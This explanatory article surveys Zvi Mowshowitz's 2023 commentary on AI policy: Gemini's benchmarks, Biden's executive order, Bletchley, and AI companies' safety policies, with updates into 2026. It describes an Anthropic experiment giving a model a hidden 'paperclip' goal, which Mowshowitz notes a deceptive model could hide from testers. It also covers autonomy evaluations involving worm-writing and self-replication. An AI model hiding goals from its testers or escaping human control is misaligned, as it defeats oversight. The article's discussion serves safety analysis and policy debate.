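# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI Policy and the OpenAI Board Crisis, July to December 2023

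## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and what did he cover in late 2023?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence and attempts to govern it in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He has a mathematics degree from Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007. He also ran MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Between July and December 2023, he wrote long commentaries on most of the documents and events that shaped AI policy that year, usually within days.

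Mowshowitz publishes the newsletter on Substack and cross-posts it to LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community to which he belongs. Commenters there argue with him, and he sometimes corrects a post as a result. He was a guest on *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose notes describe him as "an information hyperprocessor". His posts are long, and LessWrong estimated a reading time of 49 minutes for one from July 2023 about a new safety team at OpenAI.

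Mowshowitz writes two main kinds of post about AI. The first is a numbered weekly roundup that sorts the news under standing headings. *AI #129*, from 2025, has more than twenty, including "They Took Our Jobs", "Quiet Speculations" and "The Quest for Sane Regulations". The second kind covers a single story too big for the roundup. In July 2023, he opened *AI #21* by saying he would hold four stories, including Vox's profile of the AI company Anthropic, for later or for separate posts. He was still writing separate posts in April 2026, when he published three on one model, Claude Opus 4.7, between roundups 164 and 165.

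### The position he argues from

Mowshowitz's chief worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Policy documents more often use the term "catastrophic risk", which is broader and weaker because it also covers disasters from which humanity would recover, and the difference matters to him. In *On the Executive Order*, his response to President Biden's order on AI, he regretted that the statement of purpose mentioned threats to national security but not existential risk. He also responded to the order's claim that AI reflects the principles of the people who build it, writing that he would be "a lot less worried" if that were robustly true.

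On most other subjects he distrusts regulation. He founded Balsa Research, a think tank that has campaigned to repeal the Jones Act (which restricts shipping between American ports), build more housing and reform environmental review. Opponents of the order warned that one rule would lead to another. Mowshowitz called that a reasonable concern, wished people would oppose regulation as energetically on every other issue, and said he would almost always support them there. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks companies racing one another put everyone else at risk without compensating them.

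Mowshowitz is cheerful about everyday uses of AI. He sent his son to Bard, Google's chatbot, for help with homework, and he was pleasantly surprised by how much AI had been allowed into American health care. His attitude to AI regulation depends on whether a system could plausibly threaten human control, so in the same months he could ask for hard limits on training the largest models and grumble that chatbots refuse too much.

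### July to December 2023

On 25 July, Mowshowitz devoted a post to Dylan Matthews's Vox profile of Anthropic. Matthews had described an experiment in which the researcher Evan Hubinger tried to build a version of Anthropic's model Claude with a hidden secondary goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to show that training on human feedback would fail to remove the goal. Mowshowitz objected that such a test can show that a technique fails, or that it works for now, but can never give confidence that it will keep working on a more capable system. He added that a good deceiver would sometimes make the testers believe the problem had gone away.

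He then challenged Anthropic's claim that it must build frontier models, general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable of their time, because serious safety research needs them. Mowshowitz asked why current models would be advanced enough for that research. The argument works only if they fall in a narrow range, capable enough for researchers to learn something about dangerous models from them but still safe to experiment on. One commenter defended Anthropic's position by arguing that nobody knows in advance which technique will stop working at which level of capability, so it makes sense to build each generation and align it as it comes. That reply is decent if capability rises smoothly and failures show up early. Mowshowitz expects abrupt breaks instead, for instance when a model becomes smarter than the people who grade its outputs. The evidence available in 2023 was not enough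 to tell which of them was right.

He still came away with a better opinion of Anthropic. He liked its plan for a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. But he had doubts about how it would work in practice, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela then held two board seats and would need only one more vote for a majority.

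In the same post, Mowshowitz briefly discussed the commitments that the White House had announced on 21 July. Ee and O'Brien write in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that seven companies signed up voluntarily (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) and that the text was notable for singling out frontier models. Mowshowitz called the announcement "great" and left the details for that Thursday's roundup, but he wanted limits on compute, the computing power used in training, which the announcement lacked. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or of data-centre capacity, above which a rule applies. He blamed Anthropic in part for the lack of compute limits because, in his view, it had consistently failed to argue in public for strict enough rules.

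In AI companies' safety documents, an evaluation is a test of whether a model has a given capability, usually a dangerous one. In a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a company states which capabilities it can handle safely and when it would stop training or releasing models. Anthropic's RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are patterned on biosafety levels and match precautions to capabilities. OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is called the Preparedness Framework.

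| Event (2023) | Mowshowitz's post |
|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI announces its Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI smarter than people | 11 July |
| Mid-July: Vox publishes its profile of Anthropic | 25 July |
| 21 July: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Brief comment on 25 July, details left to the roundup of 27 July |
| 19 September: Anthropic publishes its RSP | 5 December |
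| 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 1 November, *On the Executive Order*, with a companion post on reactions |
| 1–2 November: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England | 7 November |
| 17–22 November: OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returns | 20 and 22 November, with more to follow |
| 6 December: Google releases Gemini 1.0 | 7 December, *Gemini 1.0* |
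| 18 December: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a beta | Later the same week |

Mowshowitz covered most of the items on the list within a week, but he took eleven weeks to cover Anthropic's RSP. Vox also published an article by him on 13 December, under a headline about a "fight for survival" over AI safety.

### How he reads a document: the Gemini post

He usually quotes a passage, responds to it, and moves on to the next. For the executive order, he first went through the White House's fact sheet, then read the order's nearly 20,000 words, and then went back to his notes on the fact sheet to add what the full text provided. He saved other people's opinions for the companion post so that the first could serve as "a clean reference going forward". He said readers could reasonably read the fact sheet section, the close reading, both, or neither.

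The post on Gemini, Google's answer to OpenAI's GPT-4, shows the same habits under more time pressure. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #27*, at the end of August, that Gemini looked "substantially superior to GPT-4" by all reports, and that he expected it to arrive in 2023 and to be the better model on release. Bettors on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a 2023 release at 82%. Google met that date with three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use and Ultra, the most capable. The public got Pro, through Bard, but most of the impressive numbers were for Ultra, which stayed inside Google.

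*Gemini 1.0* (2023) went up the next day and works through Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), roughly in order. Google's headline result was Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google compared this with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%. The benchmark's makers had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and Mowshowitz was sarcastic about Ultra beating that figure by 0.24 points ("what a coincidence"). He then examined how Google had obtained the scores for Ultra and GPT-4.

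The two scores came from different prompting methods. The 86.4% was a "5-shot" score, meaning the model was given five sample questions with answers before each new one. For the 90.04%, Ultra generated 32 separate chains of reasoning per question. If enough of them agreed, Google took the consensus answer. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. Google's table reports scores for both models under both methods.

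| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Ultra therefore leads by 2.75 points with the elaborate method and trails by 2.7 with the plain one. Mowshowitz correctly observed that Ultra gains a lot from the extra reasoning while GPT-4 hardly gains at all, and that Ultra has the weaker baseline. He also pointed to reports that GPT-4 could reach 89% with more inventive prompting, which would cut the lead to about a point. Although Google included the like-for-like scores in its table and ran GPT-4 through the 32-chain method itself, its headline comparison used different methods for the two models.

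To compare the models overall, he averaged the benchmarks for which Google gave a GPT-3.5 score, getting 61 for GPT-3.5, 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra. If GPT-3.5 counts as 3.5 and GPT-4 as 4, half a unit equals about 18 points, and Ultra's extra point puts it at 4.03 "GPTs". He raised this to 4.1 because he thought gains matter more near the top of a scale.

Mowshowitz's calculation is cruder than it looks but holds up reasonably well. His averages match eight rows of Google's table, with the 32-chain MMLU score for both models; the 5-shot scores would have given about 4.01. Ultra's 7.4-point lead on HumanEval, a coding test, nearly cancels its 7.5-point deficit on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Google found that a little extra training on material resembling HellaSwag raised Ultra's score to 96%, and hinted that similar material in GPT-4's training data had helped its score. Without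 HellaSwag, the figure is about 4.06. In all these versions Ultra is slightly better than GPT-4, well short of "substantially superior", and Mowshowitz still expected OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo to be better for practical work with text. Such margins look tiny by late 2026, when the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

One of Mowshowitz's inferences was wrong. Google had published a chart comparing the four Gemini models (Ultra, Pro and two sizes of Nano), along with the parameter counts of the two Nano models. Mowshowitz called this "a massive hint" about the size of Pro and Ultra. A LessWrong commenter extrapolated from the chart and got about 13 billion parameters for Pro and 26 billion for Ultra, implausibly small for a model that had used so much of Google's hardware. The commenter concluded that the chart's scale was useless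 for estimating model size.

Mowshowitz's post did not at first treat Google's Gemini demonstration video as a fake. The video appeared to show the model watching a live camera feed and chatting about what it saw. A reader objected that Google had given the model still photographs and written prompts, then assembled the video. Mowshowitz answered that this would be "more fake than I realized", put a correction at the top of the post, and changed his verdict to "Yes. Just yes. Shame on Google on several levels." *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (Bouchard, 2023), a forum post that had shared the video as "fun and impressive", later carried a similar warning and a note that Google had unlisted it. Mowshowitz said the video had mostly bored him even when he believed it, though he allowed that he was probably underrating it.

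Google's safety section covered familiar harms such as hate speech, harassment and factual error. Mowshowitz thought that was the correct scope for a model that broke no "scary new ground". He doubted that the work on factual accuracy had achieved much, but admitted he might be misreading the numbers. He probably was, since Google reported that its training had roughly halved the rate of inaccurate answers. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions sounded to him like the work of "the fun police". The precaution he valued most was releasing Pro while holding back Ultra, though Google had not described this as a precaution. He reasoned that Pro was too weak to do harm, so its users would serve as a huge beta test for the stronger model.

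*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, an outside comparison from January 2024, supported his low opinion of Pro. It rated Pro far below GPT-4 on text and code overall, though ahead of two leading open models and better than GPT-4 at translation. It also found Pro's text less safe and trustworthy than that of GPT-4 or even Llama 2, Meta's open model. This suggests that he accepted the ordinary safeguards rather easily, though it doesn't refute his claim that Pro was "harmless", which was about what the model was able to do.

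The benchmark reporting did worry him. He wrote that he watches how honestly DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reports capabilities "as an important sign for their commitment to safety", and he saw signs here that it was willing to "twist quite a ways". Outsiders have to take a lab's word for most of what it finds in its own models, so he cares more about a flattering comparison on an exam than about the exam itself. He was undecided about Google's commercial prospects. It had the talent and the money, but its bureaucracy could waste both. He thought Google was a long way from beating OpenAI, but that it was the only rival that might be "in the game".

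## What did he find in Biden's Executive Order and at the Bletchley summit?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Mowshowitz read the order the day after Biden signed it, and wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from within the government.

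The part on AI-generated images, audio and text is typical. Officials write reports on the problem, then guidance, then more guidance 180 days later. A council on government purchasing may then take the guidance into account. Mowshowitz found much the same in the parts on workers, privacy and health care.

He did find some substantive provisions. He liked those that made it easier for skilled immigrants to get visas and those that tightened checks on who can buy synthetic DNA. Another would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers, much as banks do. But he thought "the biggest game in the whole document" was a duty to report the largest models and data centres.

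### The reporting thresholds

| What triggers a report | Threshold | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | Its plans, its security measures, who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of tests in which people try to make it do harm |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | The same |
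| Owning or acquiring a computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | That it exists, where it is and how much computing power it has |

The Commerce Department could change these numbers at any time. A company that filed its report could then do as it liked.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a reportable model, one that takes 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which the same cluster could repeat in 3,140 seconds, or about 52 minutes. Mowshowitz quoted both results from a Twitter user, George Mathew. Both times require every chip to run at its theoretical maximum, which never happens in practice. At 40% of the maximum, the training runs would take about 29 days and a little over two hours.

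Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told Mowshowitz that the cluster threshold meant roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that no cluster that big was publicly known. The model threshold was also high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's largest open model in 2023, would then need 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/120 of the threshold. Mowshowitz concluded that probably no existing model met the model threshold, although GPT-4 might, and that the next generation plausibly would.

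He thought the numbers were well chosen, because lower ones would have seemed unreasonable and provoked more resistance, while higher ones would have had too little effect. He took comfort from a Twitter user who was generally sceptical of AI regulation but "not at all mad about the numbers they picked".

One LessWrong commenter disagreed, calling 10^26 far too high for a rule that only makes companies tell the government what they are doing. The commenter argued that very few companies train models anywhere near that size, and that reporting is a small burden compared with what the government would learn. The commenter also thought the public was unlikely to side with companies that admitted their technology could cause extinction and then refused to disclose their plans. Mowshowitz replied that a substantially lower threshold would have been a strategic error and very hard to get the Biden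 administration to accept, though he said he might be wrong. In another reply, a commenter guessed that stricter rules would later apply above the same threshold, which made a high threshold easier to accept.

On the merits, the commenter was right. Mowshowitz repeatedly told the order's opponents that a report costs almost nothing compared with a training run, so cost was no reason to exempt a model trained with 10^25 operations. He also believed that any model that passed 10^26 and improved on its predecessors would pose substantial existential risk. If so, the government would start getting reports only once the danger was serious. His case for 10^26 was political, and the anger that even this threshold provoked suggests his argument had some merit.

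In his companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), he warned that the order's threshold of 10^26 operations might eventually have to come down, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Wissner-Gross (2026) reports in *Welcome to December 6, 2026* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that the company therefore wants rules to start at 10^25.

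### His complaints

Mowshowitz called the definition of AI the order's one big mistake. The definition, copied from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked what would happen if a system generated its own objectives. He also questioned whether the image generator DALL-E would count as AI, and said an automated toilet flusher might. He asked GPT-4 for a better definition and preferred the result. The excess breadth probably mattered less than he feared, since the duties on companies depended on the compute thresholds and on a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model".

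He mostly admired the narrower definition. It covers models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. It also requires "at least tens of billions of parameters", which he read as a minimum of 20 billion. He would have preferred the definition to describe that size as typical, not required, because he could imagine a 13-billion-parameter model becoming dangerous before long. He also wondered how many models would now appear with 19 billion parameters, just below the minimum.

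His other complaint was that Biden made companies report by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. "Seriously can we please stop doing that", Mowshowitz wrote, though he called the reporting requirement itself eminently reasonable. He didn't suggest another legal basis for it, and without one the president could only have asked companies to report voluntarily.

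### The critics

In the companion post, Mowshowitz found that people worried about AI were cautiously optimistic about the order, while many of the unworried were "unhinged".

Some critics wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Jim Fan of Nvidia pointed out that someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and have it pick targets by ethnicity, using a model with fewer than 100 million parameters. Mowshowitz answered that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its owner intends, and that once its weights are public, someone will do whatever can be done with it. Regulating uses would also require monitoring what everyone asks every general model to do, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few huge data centres. Fan's example does show that a compute threshold misses some dangerous systems, but it is a weaker objection to this order,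 most of which dealt with particular uses of AI.

Others feared what the order would become. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that agencies would gradually convert voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". The investor Paul Graham worried that because computing power grows exponentially, government control over private computing would have to as well. Mowshowitz granted that such worries were reasonable and agreed that the order laid groundwork for regulating compute. He wrote, "Ultimately, yes, the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point".

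That makes his impatience with the critics harder to defend. One Substack reader asked whether now wasn't the best time to push back, if death by a thousand cuts was plausible. A LessWrong commenter thought the angriest opponents were acting wisely, given their beliefs. The commenter added that the order had introduced terms such as "model weights" and "compute threshold" into government, which would make later rules easier to write. Mowshowitz himself hoped the order would lead to real restrictions, so he could hardly call people hysterical for expecting them. His case was stronger when he asked the critics for another way to stop companies from building something lethal, and as far as he could see, they were offering to do nothing.

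Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a different charge in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), calling the order "a clear case of regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had shaped the rules to keep rivals out. He wrote that lobbyists for today's leading technology companies had supplied the input for Biden's order. He asked readers to imagine that early regulators had let only IBM build large databases and had also let it help write the rules.

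Mowshowitz answered charges of this kind by asking what compliance would cost. Filling in a form is a small expense for a developer that can pay for 10^26 operations. The rule also exempts every small company, so it is hard to see it as regulatory capture, whoever lobbied for it. Another critic said the order effectively banned large open models because developers would have to report how they protect the weights. Mowshowitz replied that they could send an email saying they had posted the weights on a file-sharing site. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who favour open models, noticed that the order contained no licensing requirement and judged it good news for openness on balance.

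Sinofsky was more convincing about executive orders in general. Trump had reversed several of Obama's on his first day in office, and Biden had reversed several of Trump's. Sinofsky compared building anything under those conditions to working under the constant threat of a reorganisation. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

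### The Bletchley verdict

Mowshowitz noticed that China was missing from the order's list of international partners. As far as he could tell, nobody in Washington had tried to contact the Chinese government. At Bletchley, a Chinese vice minister spoke about AI safety alongside the American commerce secretary, and China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. That was enough for Mowshowitz to declare the meeting a success. He was also pleased that the British government had used it to get the largest AI companies to publish safety policies.

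He was less pleased with the wording of the declaration. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Mowshowitz wanted them to say "existential" or "extinction", but he thought this was about as much as anyone could reasonably have got, and more than he would have expected six months earlier. He also read the text as outlining two regimes, with countries setting their own rules for ordinary AI and cooperating on the risks of frontier models.

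The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, disappointed Mowshowitz more. Sunak had spoken plainly about extinction before the summit but avoided the subject in his closing speech, presumably to preserve the consensus. He had also told the public not to lose sleep over existential risk because experts disagree about it. Mowshowitz didn't see why that disagreement should reassure anyone, though he agreed with Sunak that governments should act before the experts settle the matter.

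A group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, had just shown that stronger language was possible. In a joint statement, they said AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They called for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, and for red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. Mowshowitz thought the statement was serious, but he didn't know how much influence the Chinese signatories had in Beijing. The scientists' signatures also didn't commit any government to act.

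Ian Hogarth ran the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government team that was about to become the AI Safety Institute. He claimed four wins for the summit:

- 28 countries and the EU had agreed that AI poses significant risks, and Bengio would chair an international report on the science.
- The leading companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release.
- The United States was setting up a sister institute, and Britain had agreed a partnership with Singapore.
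- The next two summits had hosts.

Mowshowitz called these modest but real wins and said he would have made the same speech in Hogarth's job. He still had reservations about most of them. He noted that people often boast of raising awareness when they haven't done anything else, and that national security officials still seemed to worry only about foreign adversaries misusing AI. He considered testing a key part of any realistic plan, but not a whole plan. He saw cooperation between Britain and America as the easiest kind to achieve, and thought nothing would last without China.

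The second win, the deal to vet models before release, was the most concrete, and Quartz's report on the summit also listed it among the main results. The deal depended on the companies' goodwill and on whether a government team could do the work. Hogarth's taskforce was 18 weeks old and claimed 150 years of combined research experience, but he said persuading leading researchers to join had been his hardest problem. Mowshowitz was impressed that it had hired so well on government salaries, and waited to see results.

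Critics of the summit disagreed about what was wrong with it. PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* (2023) complained that governments were neglecting the damage technology does now. The AI researcher Gary Marcus and a number of trade unions signed a letter calling the summit a lost opportunity and saying big tech had dominated it. The campaign group Control AI objected that the declaration did not mention extinction. Mowshowitz has little patience with the idea that present and future harms compete for attention, since measures such as securing infrastructure help with both. On LessWrong, a commenter asked why Britain had gathered its own coalition when the United Nations already included every country. Mowshowitz agreed that a full framework would eventually need Russia and even North Korea, but he expected that to be much easier with China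 on board.

He concluded that in five years people might remember Bletchley as a watershed or as a day when nothing important happened, and that neither would surprise him.

### What came of them

South Korea held its summit in Seoul in May 2024, and France held one in Paris in February 2025, after the American government had changed. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris meeting that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Mowshowitz titled his post on the meeting *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

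The institutes lasted, though Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to the American body for security testing. Of Hogarth's four wins, government testing has held up much better than the consensus.

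On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an AI order of his own. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), it sets up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, an adviser who had left the White House, and quotes a clause saying nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

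Mowshowitz didn't believe the clause. He called the scheme effectively a licensing regime, because no leading company would refuse the president. Officials could delay a release or choose who got early access, and they had already blocked some companies from using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. He wanted the civilian testing centre in charge and feared that the National Security Agency would be. He also regretted that the order covered only cyberattacks and did nothing about models that companies use internally. He still preferred it to no order. He thought it was too late to write rules that were harder to abuse, like the frontier-model parts of Biden's order.

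This is close to what Thierer had said about Biden's order in 2023, when Mowshowitz was telling people to look at what the text required. The two orders differ in a way that helps Mowshowitz's case. A company that reported a training run in 2023 was free to carry on, whereas the 2026 order gives officials a say in when a model comes out, under criteria that the public can't read. This time, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) made a similar argument, that the order rules out mandatory licensing and sets up the framework for it in the same section.

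Definitions were again a problem. Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (2026), considers "covered frontier model" the hardest part of the order to implement, because a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone can become a potent cyber weapon when someone connects it to other software. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, bet that officials had classified the process to hide that they couldn't agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

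Britain has meanwhile returned to the idea of an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four parts: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

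Burnham's language about losing control is much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted at Bletchley than "catastrophic" was, although the announcement doesn't mention extinction either. Mowshowitz also remarked in 2023 that Britain had little domestic AI policy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government still wants the international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

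## What did he think of the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves?

On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the largest AI companies published their safety policies at the British technology secretary's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Mowshowitz reviewed the policies in December and spent most of his post on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the only one he thought used "words intended to have meaning".

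### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Its safety levels were as follows:

| Level | Models | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Claude 2 and its rivals, with early signs of dangerous abilities | Security against opportunistic thieves, ordinary release practices |
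| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of autonomy | Security that criminals are unlikely to beat and states can beat only at significant expense; no release until experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Undefined, but Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined |

Anthropic promised to test each model for the next level's abilities every three months, and also whenever its effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a technique that doubles efficiency counts as doubling compute. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could then quadruple its effective compute before the next test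 and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

If the alarm went off and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it concluded the test had been too sensitive. Otherwise, it had to define the next level and put the security measures in place before resuming. If a model had already overshot into the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

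The alarm for autonomy used tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's five examples included writing a worm that spreads to undefended computers and training another company's model to insult anyone who asks its birthday. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and passed if any try succeeded. The alarm went off if the model passed at least half the tasks.

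This is a sensitive test. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten, so it passes the task 65% of the time. At a 5% success rate, it still passes 40% of the time. Passing three of the five tasks triggers the alarm. If the success rate is the same on every task, the 10% model triggers it 77% of the time and the 5% model 32% of the time. These figures assume that the tries are independent, and a model that keeps failing for the same reason would pass less often.

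### What he liked and what he didn't

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic "major kudos". He liked its security commitments and its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a promise he thought it had already begun to keep. He also praised its rule of judging a model by what it could do after extra training that cost up to 1% of the original training. Anthropic did this because someone who stole a model could cheaply undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

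His biggest complaint was that ASL-4 had no definition. Anthropic had guessed that an ASL-4 model might survive and copy itself in the real world indefinitely, while people could still stop it with a focused effort. Mowshowitz expected that stage to be very short. The policy's precautions were mostly against theft and misuse, but with an ASL-4 model he would worry about the training run itself and about the staff who read the model's outputs. He wanted Anthropic to publish at least a provisional list of warning signs.

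He also wanted companies to justify training such a model at all. He took this idea from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares wrote that he would be less alarmed if developers stopped scaling by default and listed the conditions under which they would need to scale further.

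Mowshowitz objected to safety policies that used words like "unlikely" instead of numbers. Anthropic considered an ASL-3 model unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the real world. He wanted to know how unlikely, and hoped for 99.9% confidence that it couldn't, with 99% as the bare minimum.

The safety buffer depends on capabilities rising smoothly with effective compute, and Mowshowitz didn't trust that they would. A sixfold margin gives no protection if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between two tests. Anthropic planned to respond to an overshoot with a post-mortem and perhaps more frequent tests. Mowshowitz answered that an overshoot would prove the company's whole understanding of scaling wrong, and that adjusting the numbers wouldn't fix it. Dario Amodei had partly supported this doubt at Bletchley, where he said that the general trend was predictable but that nobody could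 easily predict when a model would acquire a specific dangerous skill.

The policy also let Anthropic loosen its rules in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Simeon Campos, a critic who wanted AI companies to adopt standard risk management, called this sort of exception a "White Knight Clause" and pointed out that every company can find someone worse to race against. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic's version was narrow but still wanted it removed. He thought a company that decides to race should have to break its own policy openly and take the consequences. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the more common excuse that danger from other companies' models made danger from its own acceptable.

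He disliked the name too, because "responsible scaling" presupposes that scaling can be responsible. He preferred "responsible deployment policy", since the firmest commitments were about releasing models.

Mowshowitz wrote that he was reading Anthropic's policy "as if I do not trust you", because other companies might copy the rules and whoever applied them would be under great pressure. He wasn't entirely consistent about how much the effort was worth. When Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, Mowshowitz wrote that this shouldn't be dismissed as cheap talk. At the end of the post, he called all the companies' policies cheap talk until they could be enforced. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about Anthropic's sincerity and the second is about enforcement.

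### The other companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, scored the policies by giving each company up to two points on each of 42 practices. Their review appeared through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Mowshowitz introduced the scores as the British government's grades, but the government had only asked for the policies and published a list of good practices.

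| Company | Score | Mowshowitz's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | The best, and a possible basis for something stronger |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Good ideas about checks before and during training, but nothing binding |
| Microsoft | 75% | Left the matter to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 74% | Clearly second best, with good principles but no commitments |
| Amazon | 58% | Generic corporate language |
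| Meta | 48% | No intention of acting responsibly |
| Inflection | Not scored | No content |

He thought the scores underrated OpenAI. Only one point out of 84 separated OpenAI from DeepMind and Microsoft, so the scores hardly distinguish the three. OpenAI had lost marks mainly because it hadn't yet published its main policy, but Mowshowitz gave it credit for spending more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. So he ranked OpenAI second more for its record than for its document. MIRI also published rankings by Soares, who put OpenAI close behind Anthropic, and by Matthew Gray, who ranked the two equally.

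He was harshest about Meta, because it would not promise to keep a model's weights private even if the model proved dangerous enough.

### The argument about RSPs

Safety researchers had been arguing about RSPs on LessWrong, and Mowshowitz used his December post to judge their arguments. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that anyone who calls for a pause needs to say what would end it, and that a good RSP includes that condition. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the RSP idea, thought a very good one could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called that figure "wild", and Christiano explained that he was also assuming international regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, thought a worldwide pause would be best but wasn't available, and that RSPs were a "robustly good compromise".

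Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that no test result would make Anthropic stop. He said an alarm only obliged the company to put security measures in place, which it could do whenever it liked. Hubinger told another critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and printed in bold on the second page. Anthropic had promised to pause if its precautions fell behind. But the precautions most likely to fall behind were those for ASL-4, a level Anthropic hadn't defined, so Habryka had the better reading of what the policy then required. Mowshowitz agreed with Habryka.

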